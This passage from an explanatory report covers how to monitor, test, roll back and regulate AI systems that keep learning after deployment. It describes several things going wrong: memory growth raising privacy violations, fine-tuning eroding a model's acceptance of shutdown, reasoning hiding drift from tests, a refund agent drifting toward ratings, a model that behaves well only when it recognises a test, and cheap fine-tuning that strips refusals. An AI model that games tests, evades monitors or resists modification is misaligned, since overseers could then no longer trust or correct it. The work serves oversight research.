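The simulated histories also supply training data for the forecasts, because each contains examples of a system's state, what it experienced next and how it later behaved. A predictive monitor trained on them estimates how a deployed copy will behave after, say, another month of similar work. It should also indicate how uncertain each forecast is and flag copies that are becoming hard to predict, so that the developer can test them sooner or pause their learning. Bigelow and colleagues have built a simple version for single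 conversations, which predicts how a model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, did the measuring part of such a scheme. They gave AI office assistants long streams of ordinary work, including about 4,000 simulated interactions at a medical practice. After every 200 interactions, they ran the same 40 requests against a read-only copy of the assistant's memory, so the tests couldn't add to it. They also ran each request without memory. They attributed an unsafe answer to memory only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content came from something stored. For example, an assistant might include one patient's records in a reply to another patient.

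The researchers had to keep the requests the same because the work itself can become riskier. When they ran an email agent on the mailbox of an employee at Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations built up as the emails became more numerous and sensitive, whether or not the agent had memory. Someone who only counted the violations might have blamed memory for all of the increase.

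On a fixed set of requests, violations caused by memory typically rose as the memory grew, even though nobody was attacking the assistants. In the simulated workplaces, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of 30 to 50 per cent of requests, while one that favoured recent entries often stayed between 10 and 20 per cent. These rates are higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers used requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run. On randomly chosen requests, the rates were lower but still rose as the memory grew.

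*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) periodically tested the safety of one agent, built on Qwen3-32B, as it accumulated experience from harmless web tasks over more than 800 steps. Its rate of unsafe behaviour on a standard test rose from about 52 to over 55 per cent and never returned to its starting level. The change is small and comes from one run, so it is much weaker evidence than the increases that Al-Tawaha and colleagues found across many memory designs.

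### Small differences and several end states

Forecasts work only if similar histories lead to similar behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this fails in chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 describes how readily the shop's agent grants refunds, and each update doubles the difference in this number between two copies. Copies that start 0.001 apart will be about 0.5 apart after nine updates. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four updates.

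A system may also have several stable end states, known as attractors. Suppose each update changes the agent's readiness to refund, x, as follows:

x → 3x² − 2x³

An agent that starts at 0.45 moves to 0.43, then 0.39, and eventually approaches 0. One that starts at 0.55 moves to 0.57, then 0.61, and eventually approaches 1. If every simulated agent starts below 0.5, the evaluators will see only agents that become strict, no matter how many they run. Something similar could happen if generous refunds earn high ratings, the ratings encourage more refunds, and customers come to expect them.

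Testers can demonstrate chaos with one pair of diverging histories and discover a new end state from a single history, but to rule out either, they would need to know about every state the system could reach. Nobody has established how common these problems are in deployed AI systems. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that shuffling past interactions usually mattered less than how much the memory contained, which is mildly encouraging for forecasting. But one memory design was quite sensitive to order, and the refund agent changed abruptly after a single rewarded mistake.

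Developers can try to avoid these problems by using a contractive update rule, which shrinks the differences between copies. If each update moves the agent halfway to what its latest experience suggests, two copies that start apart but have the same experiences will be about a thousand times closer after ten updates. However, the effect of an early lesson shrinks just as fast, so the system becomes easier to predict because it forgets. The rule may therefore suit a system's general tendencies better than the facts it needs to remember.

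Pacchiardi and colleagues also suggest stopping the system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, and adding circuit-breakers that pause or reverse learning when a monitor can no longer track the system. They accept that it may be impossible to build a general-purpose learning system without chaos or several end states, but think researchers should experiment on current systems before concluding this.

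### An instrument for detecting drift

Evaluators of any version have to distinguish drift from chance, because a model can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a test with a known precision. Thirty questions test whether a model would turn down money, access or autonomy that its task doesn't need, and another 30 test whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these questions has six wordings. Another 35 are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A different language model judges whether each answer is acceptable.

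Every version answered all the questions twice. Because the version was the same both times, any measured difference between the two sets of answers is noise. On the self-interest questions, this noise was typically about 3 percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness, and only 2 to 16 per cent came from the judge, so adding questions improves precision more than finding a better judge. Results for the same model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so evaluators should compare versions on the same server.

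The smallest drift on self-interest that the instrument would detect 80 per cent of the time was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B with its reasoning on, when the model answered acceptably about 95 per cent of the time. It was about 6.5 to 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. For harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Halving these thresholds takes four times as many questions.

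To check that the test detects real drift, Kaplan trained both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The table shows the change in acceptable answers on self-interest, in points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers in training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
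| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The Qwen model trained on 75 per cent harmful advice looked almost unchanged with reasoning on, but with reasoning off it had drifted by 30 points. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning hid roughly four-fifths of the drift. The model's reasoning was usually as acceptable as its answers, so it was not reaching bad conclusions and then concealing them. Perhaps the training mostly changed how it answers directly, since the examples contained no reasoning, or perhaps reasoning lets its original safety training take effect. Operators often shorten or turn off reasoning to save money, so evaluators should test models with reasoning on and off.

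An average over all kinds of behaviour can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds, the overall change was within the noise, but the share of acceptable answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes that researchers will eventually be able to look inside a model after each update and check whether the mechanisms behind its refusals have survived. Kaplan's results are partly encouraging. Readings of the model's internal state moved steadily as the share of harmful advice in its training data rose, even when its answers with reasoning on did not change. But training on correct advice alone had already moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful advice later did. Such readings would change constantly in a system that is always learning, and overseers would have to work out which changes mattered.

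Kaplan's main comparisons isolate the effect of harmful advice, but an overseer also needs to know what harmless training did. Training on correct advice alone reduced refusals of harmful requests by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off and by 19 points in Llama, compared with the original models. The overseer should therefore compare the current system with the version that passed the original tests. Both models were small, and Kaplan caused the drift deliberately in a single round of training. The questions also look like tests, so they could miss drift in a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

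### How many prompts a test needs

Serious failures are usually rarer than the answers Kaplan measured, which makes changes in them harder to detect. The approximate number of independent prompts needed for each version is

n = (2.8/(p₂ − p₁))² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. To tell a failure rate of 2 per cent from one of 4 per cent, an evaluator needs

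(2.8/0.02)² · (0.0196 + 0.0384) = 19,600 · 0.058 ≈ 1,140

prompts for each version. The table shows the number for other changes, and the number of answers needed to test 5,000 separately learning copies once.

| Change in failure rate | Prompts per version | Answers for 5,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | about 130 | 0.7 million |
| 2% to 4% | about 1,140 | 5.7 million |
| 0.4% to 0.9% | about 4,000 | 20 million |
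| 52% to 55% | about 4,300 | 22 million |
| 2% to 2.2% | about 80,600 | 403 million |

These figures assume that every prompt provides independent evidence. Different wordings of the same question don't, and in Kaplan's data this overlap multiplied the variance by up to three. With three times the variance, the test would need about 3,400 prompts instead of 1,140.

A single shared model is much easier to test thoroughly than thousands of separate ones, but any fault that the tests miss reaches every user. A service like Composer that releases a new version five times a day would need 5,700 answers a day to check each version for a rise from 2 to 4 per cent. If every Fortune 500 company had its own model that updated every minute, as Chan imagines, the same check would take about 820 million answers a day.

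Testing many copies also produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 copies have gone from 2 to 4 per cent and the rest haven't changed. The test will detect about 80 of the 100, but it will also flag about 120 unchanged copies by chance. Somebody then has to investigate about 200 copies, while about 20 that got worse remain in use. Making even one false alarm unlikely across all 5,000 copies would require a stricter threshold and about 4,000 prompts per copy.

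All the copies started from the same version, so the evaluators can save some effort by measuring that version's failure rate very precisely once. Its term in the formula then almost disappears, and each copy needs about 750 prompts instead of 1,140. They can also test a random sample of copies. If 1 per cent have drifted badly, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Finding one can reveal a problem with the design, but the other 49 or so bad copies will still be in use.

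Slow drift is hard to detect if evaluators compare each version only with the one before. Suppose the failure rate starts at 2 per cent and rises by 0.2 percentage points with every update. Detecting the first rise would take about 80,600 prompts per version, and evaluators using 1,140 would probably miss every rise. After ten updates the rate would be 4 per cent, and 1,140 prompts per version would probably be enough to detect the difference between the tenth update and the original. Evaluators should therefore keep the original version and its test results for as long as the system is in use.

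### Limiting and approving changes

Limiting how far learning can move a system from its tested version can reduce the testing it needs. If the system learns through an adapter, the developer might limit the adapter's size or the KL divergence it causes on a fixed set of safety questions. Such a limit protects only the behaviour that the developer thought to measure. It also restricts useful learning, and may be too tight for a customer who wants the system to master an unfamiliar field.

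A legible update lets people and other models inspect what the system has learned. The record can also show how much weight to give it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, that tests whether agents remember what a stored statement entitles them to do. If a customer once wrote that all orders qualify for a refund, the shop's agent may remember the claim but should not treat it as the owner's instruction. Adding labels for the source's authority reduced unauthorized actions from 16.9 per cent to zero over 350 pairs of cases, with almost no change in success at authorized tasks. Noting the source in ordinary language helped less. A drawback of legible learning is that notes may not be able to hold some kinds of expertise.

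Developers can also require approval before the system keeps an update. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes an automated form of this, in which each new version of Composer must pass a set of tests. Chen and colleagues recommend checking whether an update comes from an acceptable source and stays within the system's permissions before considering how useful it is. Otherwise a lesson might be approved only because it saves a lot of time. They also suggest comparing the system's answers to a fixed set of questions with and without the update. If the update makes the agent skip a required confirmation, the developer can narrow the update or send it to a person for review.

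Having people approve every note soon becomes expensive. If a company has 1,000 agents that each propose ten notes a day, and a reviewer spends one minute on each note, it needs about 21 reviewers working eight-hour days. The company could let software approve routine notes and have people review only those that affect money, permissions or safety. But the bug-fixing strategies that weakened the coding agent's refusals would probably have counted as routine, so the company would still need to test how the notes together affect the agents' behavior.

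Software can also check stored notes when the agent retrieves them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looks at the request and the retrieved material before the agent answers. It caught 97 per cent of the violations at the medical practice and 98 per cent at a simulated university office, but judging from its scores, roughly half of its alarms were false. If an alarm only makes the agent answer without its memory, a false one does little harm, but paying people to review every alarm would be expensive.

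Developers will probably not all choose the same limits. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures will be enough, because they think market pressure and concern for reputation may lead only some developers to build systems that are easier to evaluate.

### Retests and rollback

Scheduled retests can catch changes that got through approval. If evaluators had tested the refund agent every 50 rounds, they would have passed it at round 50 and not tested it again until round 100, by which time it would have refunded too freely for 40 rounds. More frequent tests shorten this delay but cost more. Evaluators could therefore base the schedule on how much a copy has learned, and add a test after an unusual update or a sudden change in behaviour. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that evaluators state how long they expect a result to remain valid and what should trigger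 a new test, regardless of what the law requires.

Fixed tests can also become outdated because the right answers change. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers that should match do match. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed since its release. The shop's agent should make the same refund decision whether or not the customer mentions leaving a rating. The evaluator doesn't need to know the current refund policy to notice a difference. But an agent that refunds everyone would pass, so metamorphic testing can only supplement tests with known answers.

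When a test finds a fault, the developer can roll the system back to an earlier version. If the system learns by changing its weights, this requires keeping old copies of the weights, and the system loses everything it learned after the restored copy was saved. A fault that took three months to notice could mean losing three months of learning. If the developer has kept the training records, it can try to repeat the useful training without the bad examples, but it first has to identify those examples.

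Deleting a bad note is easier, but its effects may have spread. Suppose the shop's agent writes a mistaken refund rule on Monday, uses it in a program on Tuesday, and another agent copies the program on Wednesday. Deleting Monday's note leaves both copies of the program in use. To repair the system, the developer needs a log that links each lesson to its sources and to everything the agents made from it. Chen and colleagues surveyed 683 papers and found many methods for blocking bad updates or limiting their immediate effects, but little evidence on repairing everything derived from a bad update or on whether the fault returns once learning resumes. Rollback also can't recover money the shop has already refunded.

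### How continued learning can help overseers

Overseers can already read a model's answers and often its written reasoning. If the system stores its lessons as text, they can also read the conclusions it has recorded over months of work. If the refund agent had written "refunds get high ratings" in its notes, a person or a monitoring program might have noticed the problem before the next unreasonable request. The notes may be incomplete or misleading, so overseers should also check whether the agent's behavior matches them.

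Continued learning can also make correction faster. A developer that finds a fault in a frozen model may have to change its instructions and wait for the next version to fix the underlying behaviour. A system that updates every few hours could learn from the corrected case the same day. The developer could also keep answers that reviewers reject out of the training data, so that the system doesn't learn to repeat them.

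Fast correction works only if the system learns the right general lesson. After a reviewer rejects one unreasonable refund, the agent might learn to refuse that customer, to refuse all refunds, or to stop treating ratings as a reason to grant refunds. Testing it on new customers, including some with good claims, would show which lesson it had learned. The experiments on Claude's behaviour in fictional dilemmas suggest that explaining the reason for a correction helps the system learn the right lesson.

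An agent that remembers its past work could also explain its decisions better. Many current systems discard their reasoning after each answer or shorten a long context, so they may lack the information to explain what they did last week. With a detailed record, the shop's agent could point to the conversation that led it to change its refund policy. This would help an investigator only if the agent reported it honestly, so a separate log that the agent can't edit would still be useful.

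## When the law treats a changed system as a new one

Retesting can show that a system has changed, but not whether the company may keep selling it. Regulators approve a particular system, so they need a rule for how much change ends the approval. If any change ended it, no system could learn without losing its approval, but if no change did, a company could get approval for a cautious version and then let it become something else. The EU and the United States have reached much the same compromise, in which the maker describes changes in advance and the approval covers them.

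A hypothetical program finds 92 per cent of lung tumours on chest scans when it goes on sale. Its maker then retrains it every month on new scans from the hospitals that use it. After a year, those hospitals are using a version that no regulator has examined.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants and many used in medical devices. Before selling one, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements on matters like accuracy, data quality and human oversight. EU device law generally requires an outside body to assess software that helps doctors diagnose disease, and this requirement makes the scan reader high-risk under the AI Act.

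The Act calls a change that ends the approval a "substantial modification", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines at point 23. A change after release qualifies if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new conformity assessment, even if only its current user will go on using it, according to *Article 43* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act.

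The word "affects" is vague. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, takes a rule of thumb from the EU's general guidance on products. A change is substantial if it creates a new hazard, raises the level of risk or goes beyond the original risk assessment, and so requires new protective measures. The provider doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change leaves unchanged. *Article 96* of the Act obliges the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which it was still preparing in June 2026.

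Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if it was "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and the technical documentation describes it. Recital 128 adds that the assessment must have covered the change, and describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Retraining software by hand every month might not fit that description. This probably makes little difference, since a change planned for in the initial assessment falls outside the definition of a substantial modification anyway.

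The Act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan leaves more room for learning, but the provider must show in advance that everything the plan allows would be acceptable.

### Which rules apply now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It did not change the definition of substantial modification or the exemption for learning systems. The table combines the regulation's dates with those in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

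| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Definitions, including substantial modification | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Conformity assessment procedure, including Article 43(4) | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

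Article 43(4) therefore formally applies now, but it will have little practical effect until the requirements also apply. The duties that apply to the scan reader could also change before 2028. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit some of the Act's requirements in those areas.

Systems already on the market get a grace period. If the maker starts selling the scan reader in 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after 2 August 2028. (Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.) The Act doesn't define a significant change in design, so it's unclear whether years of monthly retraining would add up to one.

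### The American change plan

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. A maker normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains that the plan is optional and should contain only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three parts of the plan.

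The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it must reach. For the scan reader, the change might be monthly retraining on chest scans from the same models of scanner, with every version required to find at least 90 per cent of tumours and raise false alarms on at most 10 per cent of healthy scans. The modification protocol describes how the maker will develop, validate and release each change. It might require the maker to test every version on 2,000 scans that are never used for training, report results separately for men, women and different age groups, and keep the old version in use if the new one fails. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

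Each month the maker checks whether the description covers the change and whether the new version was built and tested as the protocol requires. If both are true, it documents the change and releases the version without going back to the FDA. Otherwise it has to follow the ordinary rules, which usually means a new submission.

The plan applies to the version of the device that the FDA reviewed with it, and changing the plan generally requires another submission. Makers often get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes made under the plan. This prevents a chain of comparisons in which each device is slightly worse than the one before.

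### The scan reader under both sets of rules

The table shows how the two regimes would probably treat some changes to the scan reader, assuming that its maker gave the EU assessor the same plan and that the EU's high-risk rules already apply to it.

| Change | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retraining that passes every test | No new assessment | No new submission |
| Release of a version that finds only 88% of tumours | Probably a substantial modification | Probably needs a new submission |
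| Retraining on scans from a new type of scanner | Substantial modification if it affects compliance | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| Looking for broken ribs as well | Substantial modification, because the purpose changes | Almost certainly needs a new submission |
| Lowering the 90% minimum in the plan | Probably needs a new assessment | Generally needs a new submission |

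In both regimes the maker checks its own monthly versions, so much depends on the tests in the plan. A fixed minimum of 90 per cent limits the total decline to 2 points, however many versions the maker releases. If the plan instead allowed each version to be up to half a point worse than the last, the software could lose 6 points in a year without breaking the plan. CERRE suggests that EU regulators consider periodic reviews of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it warns that the reviews would add to companies' costs.

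Tests can also miss errors in the training data. Suppose the software overlooks 80 of 1,000 tumours. Radiologists find 50 of these, but they trust the software on the other 30, and those scans enter the next month's training data labelled "healthy". The next version learns to overlook similar tumours. If the test scans are labelled the same way, the tests will count these misses as correct answers.

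Article 15(4) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The scan reader's maker could ask radiologists to read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's answers, and use those readings to check the labels. In an American plan, the same risk would belong in the impact assessment.

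In the EU, a hospital that retrains the software itself becomes the provider of the modified system, and takes on the maker's duties, if the change is a substantial modification. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, the original maker must then give the hospital technical documentation, information on known failure modes and access for testing, unless the maker had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one.

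A change that follows the plan can still cause problems in another system. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch patients afterwards. The maker of the risk program retrains it on newer patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for the elderly. But the monitoring program was tested with the old estimates, so it may now raise alarms too late or too often, although nobody has changed it. Neither program on its own has undergone a substantial modification, and it isn't clear who should assess the combination.

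### An agent that learns differently for each user

The scan reader has one job and a clear measure of success. Suppose instead that a company gives every employee a general-purpose assistant that keeps notes on how they work. A recruiter uses hers to summarise applicants' CVs and often corrects the summaries. After six months it has learned which applicants she prefers and lists them first. Ranking job applicants is a high-risk use, but nobody decided to use the assistant for that. Meanwhile, the copy in the accounts department has learned something different.

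The EU's test for substantial modification compares a changed system with the version that was assessed, and a general-purpose assistant usually has no assessed version. Under a different rule, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a system's intended purpose to a high-risk one. CERRE thinks this rule fits badly when the purpose emerges from the agent's own behaviour rather than from a decision to deploy it. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. The guidelines might therefore cover the recruiter's assistant, but they wouldn't establish the day it became high-risk.

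It is also unclear whether a note counts as a change to the system. The Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", which suggests that learning through notes could count. But it defines training data as data used to fit a system's "learnable parameters", and input data as whatever the system receives or acquires and bases its output on, so a company could argue that its assistant's notes are only input. Lasting notes should probably be read as part of the system, since they change how it handles the same request. CERRE's proposed list of relevant changes supports this reading, since it includes revised system prompts and new data sources as well as new training.

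A company could seek advance approval for such an agent even though it couldn't list everything the agent might learn. The scan reader's maker can't list the system's future weights either, so its plan describes the training data, the procedure and the results that each version must reach. A plan for the agent could likewise allow it to learn clients' preferences and document formats while barring it from ranking people or gaining new permissions.

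Validation is harder. One set of scans can test most of what the scan reader does, but no test of reasonable size covers everything a general-purpose agent does, and the company would have to test thousands of copies. Limiting the subjects the agent may learn about isn't enough, because lessons can have effects outside their subject. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, bug-fixing strategies weakened the coding agent's refusals, and any such limit would have allowed those strategies. Advance approval therefore looks workable for an agent with a narrow job, but not yet for one that learns from whatever its users give it.

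### Changes to general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the assistant. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model remains the same model when its original developer trains it further. Another company that modifies the model can become a provider with its own duties. As CERRE explains, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The guidelines' rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

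That test is easy to apply but a poor guide to changes in behaviour. A system can change its behaviour by writing notes, which takes no training computation. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour a great deal with very little computation. Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents removing most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, has examined an alternative that measures how much a model's capabilities, or its answers to particular questions, have changed. This would catch large changes in behaviour that take little computation, but somebody would have to run the tests and decide how much change makes a new model.

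### Whether rules should centre on the model

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (June 2026) argued in *Position* that rules centred on the model fail to cover a growing share of what AI systems can do. Such rules work if developers can find a model's dangerous capabilities before release, but users can add capabilities afterwards by giving the model more computation for each answer, building better software around it, or combining it with restricted data. These additions cost far less than training a new model, and no developer can foresee all of them. Tests before release will therefore tend to underestimate what people can eventually do with the model.

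The best evidence concerns computation and software. Goemans and colleagues cite a model with 4 billion weights that matched much larger reasoning models after researchers had it combine many attempts at an answer. They also cite Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model tools such as a debugger and found a previously unknown security flaw.

They treat continual learning as a future problem and discuss it only briefly. They argue that a safe model could become unsafe if someone feeds it harmful data or if it accidentally loses its safety training. They suggest monitoring after release, but note that much depends on how developers implement the learning. They mostly have weight changes in mind, although an agent's notes and skill files already raise the same difficulty.

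There are good arguments for model-centred rules, and Goemans and colleagues themselves make some of them. The base model still limits what software can add, and many of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Only a few companies can train such models, so regulators know whom to inspect, whereas a very large number build on them. The alternatives also have problems. For example, having cloud providers watch for dangerous uses may conflict with privacy law. Developers can also improve their tests by asking what someone could get out of the model with a given budget and amount of time.

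Goemans and colleagues reply that they want to add to model-centred rules, not replace them. As widely available models improve, more people will be able to do dangerous things with them, even if the best results still require a frontier model. Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which has a stake in how duties are divided between model developers and everyone else. That doesn't make their argument wrong, and companies that build agents control things a model developer can't see, including what those agents remember.

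For continual learning, the answer depends on whether the concern is capability or behaviour. Current agents gain fairly little skill from experience, so a test of the base model may still be a reasonable guide to what the system can do. It is a much worse guide to how the system will behave, because stored notes can change behaviour without changing the weights.

### What makes a laboratory test again

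The leading laboratories' safety frameworks are also mainly about models. Goemans and colleagues describe them as focused on assessing and reducing risks before release. The typical triggers for a new assessment have been a new model, a large gain in capability or the passage of time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment once a model had improved as much as would be expected from a fourfold increase in effective training computation, or once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered new frontier models, updates with unexpectedly large gains, and significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it.

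Under wording like OpenAI's, launching a memory feature could count as a significant change. The notes an agent accumulates afterwards fit that wording less easily, because the company releases nothing new when the agent adds them. A time-based trigger like Anthropic's could prompt a new assessment at roughly the right moment. But evaluators would have to test the model together with the notes from months of work, since a frozen model with an empty store would behave just as it did in the first assessment.
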